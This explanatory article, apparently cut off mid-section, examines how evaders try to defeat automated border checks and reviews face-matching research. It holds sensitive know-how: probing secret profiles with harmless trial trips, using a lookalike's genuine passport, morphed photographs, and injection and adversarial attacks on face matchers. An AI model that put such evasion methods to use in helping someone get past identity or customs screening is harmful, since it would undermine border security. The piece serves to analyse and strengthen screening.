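# How smugglers and other evaders try to defeat automated border checks, and what robustness tests show

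## How automated border checks decide, and what an evader tries to change

Border and customs agencies use automated checks, which are software systems, to decide which travellers and goods can pass without a closer look. These systems compare faces with passport photographs, search lists of wanted people, look for contraband in X-ray images and rank travellers and cargo by risk. They pass the large majority and refer the rest to an officer, who may question a traveller, take fingerprints or open a container. An evader usually only has to avoid being referred. People try to do this by changing how they or their goods look, tampering with the photographs and records the software uses, or changing what they do.

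### A traveller's path

Before a journey begins, carriers send passenger details to the destination country, where software compares them with government records. In the United States, the Automated Targeting System does this. It compares information about travellers, vehicles and cargo with law-enforcement and intelligence data, according to Freedom Bunker's *Customs & Border Protection Has Scanned More Than 1 Billion Travelers* (2026), a repost of press coverage. The comparison can produce a risk score, a number or flag that ranks a traveller or shipment for further inspection.

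The United Kingdom now makes part of the decision before travel. From 25 February 2026, visitors who need no visa must hold an Electronic Travel Authorisation before they set out, and carriers check for it, according to the government press release *No permission, no travel*. Carriers to the EU have had a narrower duty since April 2026, which covers holders of single- and double-entry visas, according to *Entry/Exit System fully deployed across the EU* (2026) from eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's border databases. These checks all depend on the quality of the records. *AI, Immigration And The Data-Driven Border State* (2026), an article by the law firm Withers, warns that automated systems often begin by assuming that the underlying data are correct. That assumption can harm innocent travellers whose records contain errors and help a guilty traveller who has a clean false record.

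At a conventional passport gate, the traveller places the passport on a reader, which reads the chip. The gate checks the issuing country's digital signature to detect whether anyone has altered the data since issue. The signature does not prove that the passport belongs to the person holding it, so a camera takes a live photograph of the traveller. Presentation attack detection (PAD), often called liveness detection, may check this photograph for signs of a mask, a printed photograph or a screen. The gate then compares the live photograph with the one on the chip, which is called one-to-one verification.

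Most American airport checks instead use a one-to-many search, which compares a passenger's live face with every photograph in a gallery. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the rule that now governs the US system, describes a matching service that prepares a gallery for each expected flight or voyage, using photographs from passport and visa applications, earlier border inspections and other government encounters. Where the agency (CBP) has no passenger list, as with people who cross a land border on foot, it compares the face with the travel document when it can.

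In one-to-one verification, the traveller brings the reference photograph in the document, whereas in a gallery search the agency supplies it. Swapping the picture in a passport therefore doesn't change the picture that the software uses in a gallery search. However, a manipulated photograph that was accepted in a passport application could be in the gallery, because passport photographs are among its sources.

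If the system finds no match, the traveller goes to an officer. The US rule in the Federal Register (2025) provides for a manual review of the document. On entry, an officer may also take fingerprints, which a disguise that fooled the camera would not change, and every inspection booth has a fingerprint reader. British gates also refer people to an officer, and the official page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)* warns that Border Force may not always be able to explain why. This helps security because a person whom the gate turns away may never learn which check was responsible.

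### A container's path

Early decisions about a shipping container rest on paperwork. The carrier or importer declares the sender, recipient, contents and route, and software scores the shipment on those details and the history of the firms involved. Customs officers send high-scoring containers, and some they choose at random, to a scanner that passes X-rays or gamma rays through the steel. Dense material absorbs more of the beam and shows up darker or in a different colour. Image-analysis software may mark regions that look like contraband or do not fit the declared goods, and an officer decides whether to open the container.

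Staffing strongly influences the cut-off score for a search. If a port handles 5,000 containers a day and has crews to open 50, it can physically search only the top-scoring one percent, even if the next container also looks suspicious. Ngan and Grother (2025), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*, apply the same reasoning to passport offices that look for morphs, photographs blended from two or more faces so that each person matches the image. Their guidance, from the US standards institute NIST, suggests that an office might set its detector to produce no more false alarms each day than its reviewers can handle. They acknowledge that the detector then misses more real morphs.

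### Deployment in late 2026

By late 2026 face comparison was routine at the borders of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, but none of the three had finished installing it. The EU's Entry/Exit System, which replaces passport stamps for short-stay visitors with a digital record that includes a facial image and fingerprints, began operating in October 2025. The European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) declared it fully operational on 10 April 2026 at all external crossing points except those of Cyprus and Ireland. But member states could suspend the biometric checks until 6 September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Europa wciąż niegotowa na EES*. A week after that date, Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, reported that officials had informally allowed further delay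 with no end date. The US rule took effect on 26 December 2025 and lets the government photograph all non-citizens on entry and exit. CBP now uses face comparison on entry at every US airport with international arrivals and on exit at 66 airports, according to Biometric Update's *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*, which draws on the agency's October 2026 release. Exit by land is still being tested, according to Kimery (2026) in *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*. In the United Kingdom, gates that need no passport scan opened to British citizens at East Midlands Airport on 6 October 2026, according to a government announcement reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Lewis Silkin's *Contactless EGates* (2026) lists 13 airports due to have them by early 2027, and the government's *Guide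 to faster travel through the UK border*, updated on 3 November, confirms that contactless gates are in use at participating airports.

### From a face to a score

Face recognition software uses a neural network to convert each photograph into a vector, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that CBP calls a template, and then compares the vectors instead of the photographs. Developers train the network on very large collections with several pictures of each person, adjusting it until pictures of the same person produce vectors that point in nearly the same direction and pictures of different people produce vectors that point in different directions. No single number in the vector stands for the width of a nose or the distance between the eyes.

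A common way to compare two vectors a and b is cosine similarity, which multiplies them element by element, adds up the products and divides by the two lengths:

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose a template had only three numbers. A passport photograph gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a live photograph of the passport's owner, now a little older and in worse light, gives (0.8, 0.6, 0). Both vectors have length 1, so the score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A stranger whose face gives (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 against the same passport.

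The agency must then choose a threshold, the score above which the system decides that two photographs show the same person. Scores for honest travellers and for strangers overlap, so every threshold produces errors. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person comparisons the system wrongly rejects, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person comparisons it wrongly accepts. The figures below are invented, and good commercial software does much better on good photographs, but in real systems too, raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR.

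| Threshold | Same-person comparisons rejected (FNMR) | Different-person comparisons accepted (FMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 in 10,000 (0.2%) | 100 in 100,000 (0.1%) |
| 0.60 | 100 in 10,000 (1%) | 10 in 100,000 (0.01%) |
| 0.70 | 500 in 10,000 (5%) | 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) |

An airport with 10,000 honest passengers a day would send 20 to an officer at the loosest setting and 500 at the strictest. This is a strong reason to choose a loose setting, and Ngan and Grother note that agencies generally configure gates in busy, low-fraud airports to minimise false rejections. They add that a morph detector produces false alarms of its own, and an agency might compensate by making the face comparison slightly less strict, which could admit more impostors.

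CBP states that its system matches travellers at a rate above 98 percent, which means fewer than six people on a flight of 300 would be sent for a manual check. This rate describes honest travellers, so it doesn't show how often the system accepts impostors. Even a false match rate (FMR) would understate that risk if the test paired strangers at random, because a real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles him.

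The choice of threshold also depends on the size of the gallery. If a system compares one face with N photographs and the comparisons are roughly independent, the chance that a person who is not in the gallery matches somebody in it is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. At the middle threshold in the table, that chance is about 3 percent for a flight of 300 and 63 percent for a watchlist of 10,000. Even at the strictest threshold, nearly one in ten travellers who are not on the watchlist would trigger a false alarm. Agencies that search large watchlists therefore have reason to set much stricter thresholds than a passport gate needs. The same probably applies to some extent to the new British gates, because a traveller who presents no passport makes no claim of identity, so the software presumably has to search stored photographs for a match.

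### Impersonation and concealment

Evaders of face recognition want one of two opposite things. Impersonation means trying to be accepted as another person, usually the holder of a genuine passport, and it succeeds when the score is high enough. Concealment means trying not to be recognised as oneself, for example by a watchlist search, and it succeeds when the score is low enough. (NIST calls concealment "evasion".)

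Raising the match threshold makes impersonation harder but concealment easier. An impostor with a borrowed passport who scores 0.65 gets through at a threshold of 0.60 but is stopped at 0.70. A wanted man whose disguise lowers his score against his police photograph to 0.65 is caught at 0.60 but missed at 0.70. An agency can set separate thresholds for the passport comparison and the watchlist, and has good reason to, but a low watchlist threshold overwhelms officers with false alarms.

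Searches also differ in what happens after a non-match. Most travellers match no one on a watchlist and walk on, but failing to match anyone on a flight's passenger list is unusual and brings an officer. A disguise that hides someone from the watchlist may therefore get him stopped at the next comparison, because he no longer resembles his own passport photo.

A wanted person who travels under his own name can be identified from the passenger data, so he may borrow another person's passport. His face must then resemble the owner's but not his own stored photograph. With a genuine passport in a false name and his own picture, he would not need to resemble anyone else, because the one-to-one comparison would correctly match his face to the picture. Only a search against older records could then expose him. The Brussels Times' *EU rolls out biometric border system, detecting identity fraud,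 security risks* reported such a case from Romania, where biometric checks linked one traveller to two identities with separate documents. Further inquiries showed that Schengen states had refused the person entry three times.

### What an evader has to know or control

Altering appearance requires the least access, because a traveller controls his own face and a smuggler controls how goods are arranged in a load. They usually cannot see the system's score, so they cannot tell whether a change was large enough. An impostor also needs a suitable document, and a person hiding his identity needs some idea of which photographs the agency holds and how old they are. The approach is also limited because an altered appearance can attract human attention. The UK guide lists a changed appearance since the passport photograph among the common reasons for extra checks.

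Manipulating the input means changing the photograph or record that reaches the software. A morph does this at the passport application, months or years before the traveller reaches the border. An injection attack feeds false images into the data stream, bypassing the camera. An adversarial example is an input altered by computation so that a model misclassifies it. The attack is called white-box if the attacker has access to the model's inner workings and black-box if not. False entries in a customs declaration also count as input manipulation and need no computing. All of these methods require control over some point on the data's route, which is hard to get at a supervised gate, and CBP's cameras send their pictures over an encrypted connection. Control is easier to get when applicants photograph themselves at home, and Ngan and Grother list remote enrolment on people's own devices among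 the reasons for concern about morphs.

An evader can also change their behaviour, without altering their face or tampering with the equipment. Travellers and shippers choose their routes, times, companions, trading partners and the kind of check they submit to, and those choices affect the risk score. The evader needs to know, or guess, what raises it. Agencies keep most of their criteria secret, but anyone who sends enough people or goods across a border can observe which ones officers stop.

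### Who the evaders are

Goods smugglers are best placed to learn in this way because they can divide a cargo into many loads and treat seizures as a business cost. If a load costs 10 units to send and brings in 100 when it arrives, the sender breaks even after losing nine loads in ten. A check that catches half the loads reduces the sender's profit but does not necessarily end the trade.

Smuggled people have far less room for error. They rely on the smuggler's skill and contacts, and many can pay for only one or two attempts. Some intend to claim asylum, so the deception only has to last until they can make the claim. After that, they may want the authorities to know exactly who they are. The 1951 Refugee Convention restricts penalties for illegal entry in such cases, on conditions that include coming directly from danger and reporting to the authorities without delay.

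A single failure can mean years in prison for a wanted person. Some wanted people have money and time to prepare, and they will reject methods that a drug trafficker would accept. A method with a 10 percent risk of detection per crossing gives a better than even chance of arrest over seven crossings.

People who avoid surveillance may have committed no offence. Journalists, activists and members of diasporas can have reasons to keep a government from recording their movements, and recent practice gives them some cause. Biometric Update's *Border biometrics move toward better gates, or none at all* reports that data from US investigators who observe immigration arrests, including facial recognition results, reaches border agents, who can then apply enhanced screening. US citizens can lawfully decline the photograph and ask for a manual check, but non-citizens generally cannot, and refusing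 may count against their admission. Most people who avoid surveillance have small budgets, and many would tolerate an hour of questions as long as the system does not link them to a record they wanted to keep separate.

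## Theory: how people adapt to a known screening rule

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to calculate how much an evader gains by observing whom officers stop. Most of their models concern airport security, school admissions or lending, but they apply fairly well to borders if adjusted for how many attempts an evader can make and what he loses when one fails.

### Learning a profile from harmless trips

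In 1999 the US aviation authority deployed the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which compared data on each airline passenger with a secret profile and marked a small share of them for a closer search. In *Carnival Booth*, Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) argued that a terrorist group could defeat such a profile without learning what was in it. Passengers can tell when they have been selected, because guards unpack their bags or send them to a separate line. If members of the group take ordinary flights and carry nothing illegal, a search only delays them, and the group learns which members are not selected. It can then assign the attack to one of them. The profile can fail even if it flags most members, because the group needs only one person it misses.

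In their main example, staff can search 8 percent of travellers thoroughly. The profile is assumed to give the same person the same result on every trip, and the group has found a member whom it never selects. If staff choose everyone at random, that member has an 8 percent risk of being searched. If they choose 2 percent at random and 6 percent by profile, his risk falls to 2 percent, because he can only be chosen at random.

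The effect on arrests is much smaller. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search finds a weapon 75 percent of the time and that basic screening, which everyone else gets, finds it 25 percent of the time. Under random selection the chance of arrest is 0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25, or 29 percent. With the profile it is 0.02 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.25, or 26 percent. The gap is three points, though they report four. Basic screening produces most of the arrests in both systems. If it found 40 percent of weapons, the random system would stop about 43 percent of attackers, a gain of about 14 points, compared with three from using random selection instead of the profile.

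A profile can do better than random selection against people who have not tested it. If it flagged one attacker in five, the chance of arrest in the same example would be 36 percent. It loses its advantage only when it flags attackers less than 6 percent of the time. To estimate how soon testing removes the advantage, Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several invented distributions of risk scores, since the real ones were secret. When the group required four unflagged trips before an attack, the profile did worse than random selection, and when it required six, the profile no longer helped. More accurate profiles made little difference. However, the simulation kept the profile fixed and ignored the expense of trips.

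Chakrabarti and Strauss suggested hiding the profile's result from the passenger, for example by sending flagged luggage through a better scanner out of sight. The British gates that turn people away without explanation have a similar effect. They also pointed out that nobody can test a baggage scanner harmlessly, because the tester has to bring a forbidden object. That protects an airport against a terrorist group better than it protects a port against drug traffickers, who can absorb the loss of a small test load.

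In the main reply, *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?* (2006), Martonosi and Barnett argued that a trial trip can also discourage an attacker by showing him that he is on the high-risk list. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60 percent chance of being on the list. If he is, he gets thorough screening, which would stop him 85 percent of the time. Otherwise he gets basic screening, which would stop him 20 percent of the time. He will attack only if his chance of success is at least 25 percent. Without a trial trip, that chance is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 41 percent, so he attacks. With a trial trip, there is a 60 percent chance that guards pick him out, and he gives up because he now knows his chance of success is only 15 percent. If they don't, he attacks and succeeds 80 percent of the time, so his overall chance of success falls to 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent.

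This result depends heavily on his acting alone. If the group had two members and the profile rated them independently, at least one would escape selection with probability 64 percent, and the group's chance of success would rise to 51 percent. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that groups have unlimited recruits. They also doubt that the ratings would be independent, since intelligence services may know that the members are connected. Evaders also differ in how readily they give up. A trafficker who breaks even when one load in ten arrives would still go ahead with a 15 percent chance of success, so a discouraging trial trip would deter him much less.

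Both pairs of researchers would spend money on the basic check first. In Martonosi and Barnett's model, without random selection, the chance of stopping an attacker is p₁ + C(p₂ − p₁), where p₁ and p₂ are the detection rates of basic and thorough screening and C is the chance that the profile flags the attacker. They suggest 20 percent for p₁ and 50 percent for both p₂ and C. With those values, raising both detection rates by five percentage points raises the chance of stopping an attacker by five points, while raising C by five points raises it by only one and a half. Their value for C is a guess. An earlier study had put it at 90 to 96 percent, but on 11 September 2001 the profile flagged six of the 19 hijackers.

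### How much more often to search a suspect

CAPS sorted passengers into two groups, whereas a risk score lets an agency search some people a little more often than others. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, worked out how much more often it should do so. Suppose that exactly one of N people is an offender. Let p_i be the probability that it is person i, and q_i the probability that officers search person i each time he reaches a checkpoint. If he is the offender and a search always exposes him, he will reach 1/q_i checkpoints on average before officers catch him, counting the last. Officers do not know who the offender is, so the number they want to minimise is the average over everyone:

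μ = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + … + p_N/q_N

They have a fixed capacity, so the search rates must add up to a constant M. The blog post *To Catch Terrorists, Think Quantum Mechanically?* gives a short derivation with a Lagrange multiplier λ, a standard device for minimising a quantity under a constraint. One differentiates μ + λ(q₁ + … + q_N − M) with respect to each q_i and sets the result to zero:

−p_i/q_i² + λ = 0, so q_i = √(p_i/λ)

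The search rate is therefore proportional to the square root of the risk. Choosing λ so that the rates add up to M gives q_i = M√p_i / (√p₁ + … + √p_N). A person who is 100 times as risky as another should be searched 10 times as often.

Searching that person 100 times as often, in proportion to risk, takes as many searches on average as purely random selection. With q_i = Mp_i, every term in the sum equals 1/M, so μ is N/M, the same as for random selection with q_i = M/N. Suppose ten of 1,000 people are each 100 times as risky as the other 990, and officers make one search at a time. Both methods take 1,000 searches on average to find the offender, but proportional selection uses half of all searches on the same ten people. The square-root rule takes about 597 searches on average and uses 9 percent of them on those ten.

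Weaker profiling does better than random selection, though some accounts of Press's work make this unclear. UT Austin's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010) reports him as saying that racial profiling does no better than random sampling. His mathematics supports that statement only for proportional profiling.

The derivation assumes that the risk estimates are correct and that officers keep no record of whom they have already cleared. With a record, they could search each person once, from the riskiest down, and would need only about 254 searches in the example. The assumption of perfect searches matters less, because Press also solved the case in which a search can miss the offender. The search rate then rises for people whose offence is harder to recognise. The most important assumption for borders is that the p_i never change, which means that the offender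 does not notice the search rates and nobody recruits a less suspicious person in his place.

Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, objected that Press had minimised the wrong quantity. Someone who intends to blow up an aircraft passes the checkpoint with a bomb once, so officers should minimise the chance that he escapes that one check by searching the riskiest people first until capacity runs out. (Meng also noted that Press's formula can produce search probabilities above 1, which have to be capped.) Meng's measure also suits a wanted person who needs to cross a border once, while Press's suits a drug courier who crosses every month.

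Meng's numerical example has 880 people and capacity for 220 searches. Forty people each have a 1 in 100 chance of being the offender, 200 have a 1 in 400 chance and 640 have a 1 in 6,400 chance. The middle column below gives his results. The right-hand column applies the same search rates to a group that can choose whom to send and picks someone from the lowest-risk 640.

| Selection rule | Escape chance if the risk estimates hold | Escape chance if the group sends a low-risk person |
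|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | 75% |
| Square root | 33.75% | 87.5% |
| Riskiest first | 15% | 100% |

The order reverses when a group can freely choose its courier. No rule with the same capacity then does better than random selection, because the least-searched person is never searched at more than the average rate. Real groups fall somewhere between the two columns, since finding a willing and reliable courier outside one's own circle takes effort. An agency that does not know how much effort this takes has good reason to keep a substantial share of its searches random.

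### Cheap and costly features

Instead of sending a different person, an evader can change the details that the software scores. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. The screener, called the Jury, publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Each person, called the Contestant, then decides whether to change his features, knowing the rule and the effort or expense of each change. He changes them if acceptance is worth more to him than the least effort or expense that would secure it. The screener wants to classify people correctly by their original features, so she has to anticipate these changes when she writes the rule.

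"Strategic Classification" opens with the example of a school that admits pupils partly on the number of books at home, because pupils from homes with many books tend to do well. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with unread books, and the number no longer predicts how well a pupil will do.

Suppose customs officers study 1,000 past lorry loads, of which 100 contained contraband. Eighty of the smuggling loads arrived at night, compared with 45 of the 900 honest ones. Sixty came from firms less than two years old, compared with 90 of the honest ones. On past data, the hour of arrival is the better guide, because it finds more smuggling loads and flags fewer honest ones. But suppose that avoiding a search is worth 20 units to a smuggler, arriving by day costs him 1, and acquiring an older firm costs 30.

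| Rule | Smuggling loads found in past data | Honest loads searched | Smuggling loads found after smugglers learn the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search night arrivals | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0 of 100 |
| Search young firms | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 60 of 100 |

A developer who tested both rules on old records would choose the one that fails once people adapt. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that the better predictor is also the easier one to change. Agencies can build profiles on features that are hard to change, which is the most common reply to *Carnival Booth*, but these profiles are often less accurate for people who have not adapted. A feature may also be hard to acquire honestly but easy to fake. For example, a long trading history takes years to build, but a smuggler might use the name of a firm that already has one.

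Hardt and colleagues showed that a screener can sometimes plan for such changes. If pupils with more than 50 books deserve a place, and a place is worth the price of 40 more, the school can demand 90. A family with 55 books will buy the other 35, but a family with 45 won't find it worth buying another 45. But some deserving families then have to buy books they don't need. For a broad class of costs that includes this one, the researchers found an efficient method that comes close to the best possible rule. In tests on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, it was more accurate than a standard method even when spammers gamed the rule only a little and the researchers' estimate of the costs was wrong.

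For general costs, finding even a good approximation to the best rule has been proved computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this difficulty to locally optimal rules, which no small change would improve. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient method finds even these in every case. Such proofs rely on specially constructed cases, so they do not show that a particular customs rule would be hard to improve. But because of them, an agency cannot assume that regular retraining will lead it to a rule that withstands gaming.

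Keeping a screening rule secret helps, but Hardt and colleagues considered secrecy unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions. A smuggler could do this by making harmless trips and seeing which ones are stopped.

### Checking whether a feature is true

Most of this theory assumes the screener can only change the rule, so a feature that is easy to fake has to be given less weight or dropped. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds audits. In its model, a lender can check what applicants claim and punish those who lied. The expected cost of faking a feature is then the direct cost plus p × Δ, where p is the chance of detection and Δ is how much worse it is for the applicant to be caught than accepted.

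In one example, an applicant can fake his income at a cost of 0.3, fake his assets at a cost of 0.2, or earn a real credential at a cost of 0.6. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so the difference between them, Δ, is 2. If audits detect 5 percent of fakes, each fake has an added expected cost of 0.1 (5 percent of Δ). Faking assets then costs 0.3 in total, half as much as the credential, so the applicant fakes them. If audits detect 40 percent, faking assets costs 1.0 and he earns the credential instead. A useful feature that is easy to fake can therefore stay in the screening rule if auditors check it often enough.

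A smuggler is harder to deter than the applicant because he usually has no honest alternative like the credential. With the numbers above, a 20 percent detection rate is enough to make the false asset report cost as much as the credential. Without the credential, the applicant would keep lying until the total cost of lying reached the full value of acceptance, which takes a detection rate of 40 percent.

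Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also conclude that an agency should not try to eliminate gaming. A single audit rate deters only people who have a lot to lose, and deterring the last few of the others may not be worth it. Audits also accuse some honest people. When that harm is counted, the best level of auditing is the lowest one that deters gaming. An institution that does not bear the harm will tend to prefer rare checks with severe penalties, even though frequent checks with milder penalties would be better for society. Border agencies have this incentive, since most of the harm from a wrongful stop falls on travellers and importers.

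Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the evader knows the audit rate exactly, so their model does not cover how he would behave if he did not. Their work also contains no border data. An agency may not know its own detection rate unless it runs covert tests.

### Random inspection as a public commitment

A screener can also choose a strategy that works well even when evaders have studied it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it before responding. The leader's strategy can be a set of probabilities, so an evader may know that officers guard a certain road two days in three without knowing whether they will be there today.

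Suppose two roads lead into a port and customs has one patrol. A smuggler earns 10 if a load gets through on the main road and 5 on the side road, which takes smaller vehicles, and he earns nothing if the patrol stops him. If the patrol always guards the main road, he uses the side road and earns 5. If officers toss a coin each morning to choose a road, he uses the main road and earns 5 on average. The best plan is to guard the main road on two-thirds of days, chosen at random. He then earns about 3.3 on average on either road, and studying the schedule won't help him. Random inspection therefore works best when it is weighted towards the places where successful smuggling would do the most damage.

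Revealing a strategy can even help the leader, the player who commits first. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes a small abstract game in which the leader scores 2 if both players choose at the same time. If she instead commits to choosing between her two options with equal probability, and the follower knows this, he changes his choice and she scores 3.5 on average.

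The best-known early program for randomizing security schedules is ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes). Los Angeles airport police began using it in August 2007 to choose when and on which approach roads to set up vehicle checkpoints, and that November to assign dog patrols to terminals. Police cannot know who is watching them, so the program models several types of adversary, such as terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals. Each type has its own probability and its own view of which targets are worth attacking. The program then calculates how often to use each checkpoint or patrol option to give the police the best expected result, and draws a random schedule with those probabilities. Officers can override the schedule, and the program warns them if a change would make it weaker.

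Pita and colleagues report that police feedback after a six-month trial was very positive, but this does not show that fewer attackers or smugglers got through. They claim only that the schedule makes the best use of a given number of officers, provided that the values assigned to targets are accurate. Those values come from human judgement, so if a smuggler prizes a road that the police consider unimportant, the program will leave it poorly guarded consistently enough for him to notice.

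### What probing costs at a border

Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a trial trip involves almost no expense or risk, which is less true at a modern border than it was at an American airport in 2002. The traveller has to pay for the journey and may need a visa or travel authorisation. Each crossing can also leave a facial image, fingerprints and a list of fellow passengers in government records. A group that sends ten people to test a profile gives the agency ten identities and some evidence of how they are connected. A person who will cross only once and has no organisation behind him can hardly test the profile at all.

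Several layers of checks make evasion even harder. If three checks each detect 30 percent of evaders and err independently, together they detect about 66 percent. Someone who has learned to pass one still faces the other two. Pita and colleagues add that if the layers change at different times, an attacker's information goes out of date before he can use it.

But the errors are often not independent. A false identity with a clean history can pass the visa check, the watchlist and the risk score, because all three rely on the same name and records. An additional layer helps most when it uses different evidence. Chakrabarti and Strauss describe Ahmed Ressam, who took a ferry from Canada to Washington State in December 1999 with explosives in his car, intending to bomb Los Angeles airport. He was wanted in Canada and France, but the background check on his false name found nothing. When he arrived,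 a customs officer, Diana Dean, thought he seemed nervous answering routine questions and had the car searched.

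## Experiments with lookalikes and altered faces

Someone else's genuine passport can give an impostor a clean record, as the false name did for Ressam, and its chip carries a valid signature. The impostor's face is therefore the main thing that can give him away. According to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, modern passports are hard to alter, so someone who might once have inserted his own photograph can instead use a lookalike's passport.

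*Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* describes fraudulently obtained genuine passports as a key enabler of organised crime at the British border, but adds that the number of people using them is unknown because records of arrivals are inadequate. Experiments can't supply that number, but they can measure how often an officer or a program accepts the wrong face, and how much a person's appearance has to change before either rejects the right one.

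### Passport officers and strangers' faces

The best-known experiment took place at the Sydney Passport Office on a normal working day. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, asked 30 officers who assess passport applications to compare live people with photographs. Thirty-four students played the applicants. Each student handed over a card with a code number, which the officer typed into a laptop to display a photograph for ten seconds. The photograph showed either the student or the most similar-looking person the experimenter could find among the other students. The students could not see the screen and did not know when the photograph showed someone else, so their behaviour could not reveal the answer.

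The officers accepted 14 percent of the false photographs and rejected 6 percent of the valid ones. They had done the job for more than eight years on average, and some for over twenty, but the longer-serving officers were no more accurate.

Two years later, White and colleagues gave 27 officers and 38 students pairs of photographs to compare on a screen. Together they recognised 71 percent of the pairs that showed the same person and rejected 89 percent of those that showed different people. The officers took much longer than the students but did better in only one of four conditions, when they matched a new photograph to the same person's official identity document. A week after the first experiment, 28 of its 30 officers and two replacements had also taken the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs. They averaged 79 percent, compared with 81 percent for the general population.

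The second test also gives some evidence about ageing. White and colleagues suggest that an identity photograph becomes less like its owner over the years without becoming more like anyone else. An old photograph should therefore cause more false rejections than false acceptances. Old photographs could still help impostors if officers get used to excusing differences between a photograph and its owner.

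Other evidence on experience is mixed. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, mention a German study in which passport officers outperformed novices, although those with longer service did worse. White and colleagues plausibly suggest that practice fails to help because officers rarely find out whether their decisions were right.

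It is hard to say whether a real impostor would do better or worse than the 14 percent in Sydney. The students' photographs were only a few days old, and the experimenter had just 17 people of the same sex to choose from, in a very diverse group. A real impostor can look for a closer resemblance and adjust his appearance to match the photograph. *Solving the Border Control Problem* (Bobak, Dowsett and Bate, 2016) summarises an older experiment that suggests how much resemblance could matter. Supermarket cashiers accepted 34 percent of false cards when the photograph did not resemble the bearer and 64 percent when it did.

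Impostors probably also benefit from being rare. About half the photographs in the Sydney test were false, whereas nearly all travellers at a border carry their own passports. Mueller and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed a quarter of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, and nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. On the other hand, the students had no reason to be afraid. A real impostor may give himself away by his manner or fail to answer a question about the passport's owner, which photograph-matching tests don't measure.

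### Super-recognisers

Some officers in Sydney made no errors, while others scored below 70 percent on tasks where guessing would give 50. White and colleagues therefore proposed that agencies choose staff for their ability to match faces. Most research on this idea concerns super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces.

Bobak and colleagues tested seven of them on a longer version of the Glasgow test. The seven rejected 97.7 percent of mismatched pairs, compared with 88.5 percent for ordinary volunteers, so they falsely accepted about a fifth as many. A second group of ordinary volunteers, who were paid extra for accuracy, rejected 84.6 percent. They did no better than the first group because the extra money made them readier to say that two photographs matched. Lack of effort alone is therefore unlikely to explain poor results in these experiments.

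The advantage also appears in harder tasks. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognisers scored 97 percent on difficult pairs, compared with 82 percent for students. On a test modelled on passport-office fraud checks, in which people examine a list of candidates from face recognition software, they scored 76 percent and the students 46. Forensic examiners, who compare faces in detail as their job, scored 90 percent on the first test and 69 on the second, and neither score differed significantly in statistical terms from the super-recognisers'. *Selecting police super-recognisers* reports similar accuracy for the two groups when they had time to look, but super-recognisers did far better when they had only two seconds, which is closer to conditions at a busy passport desk.

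In the largest recent test, *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) analysed 270 Berlin Police officers who had completed three laboratory tests and five tests built from real police images. The 68 who qualified as super-recognisers in the laboratory did better on all five police tests. But some officers who had not qualified also did very well, so an agency that relied on laboratory tests would overlook good candidates. The 270 were volunteers from a force of about 18,000, and Ramon co-developed the police test and advises the force. The test also covers police searches for a face among many, which is a different task from comparing one traveller with one passport.

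Unusually, the Berlin test takes its wrong answers from faces that an algorithm had falsely matched to the target, so people who score well can catch mistakes that the software makes, which would be useful at borders. Super-recognisers in general may not be able to do this. According to *Individuals who are ‘super recognisers’ show superior performance on independent measures*, their judgements of similarity are closer to those of leading algorithms than other people's are. If they also share some of the algorithms' mistakes, they will add less security to an automated gate than their scores suggest.

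### When the software answers first

An officer who supervises automated gates usually sees the algorithm's result before deciding. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, imitated this by labelling pairs of faces "same", "different" or "unresolved". They told 30 students that some labels were wrong and to ignore them all. The students identified 69 percent of mismatched pairs when the labels were correct and 61 percent when they were wrong.

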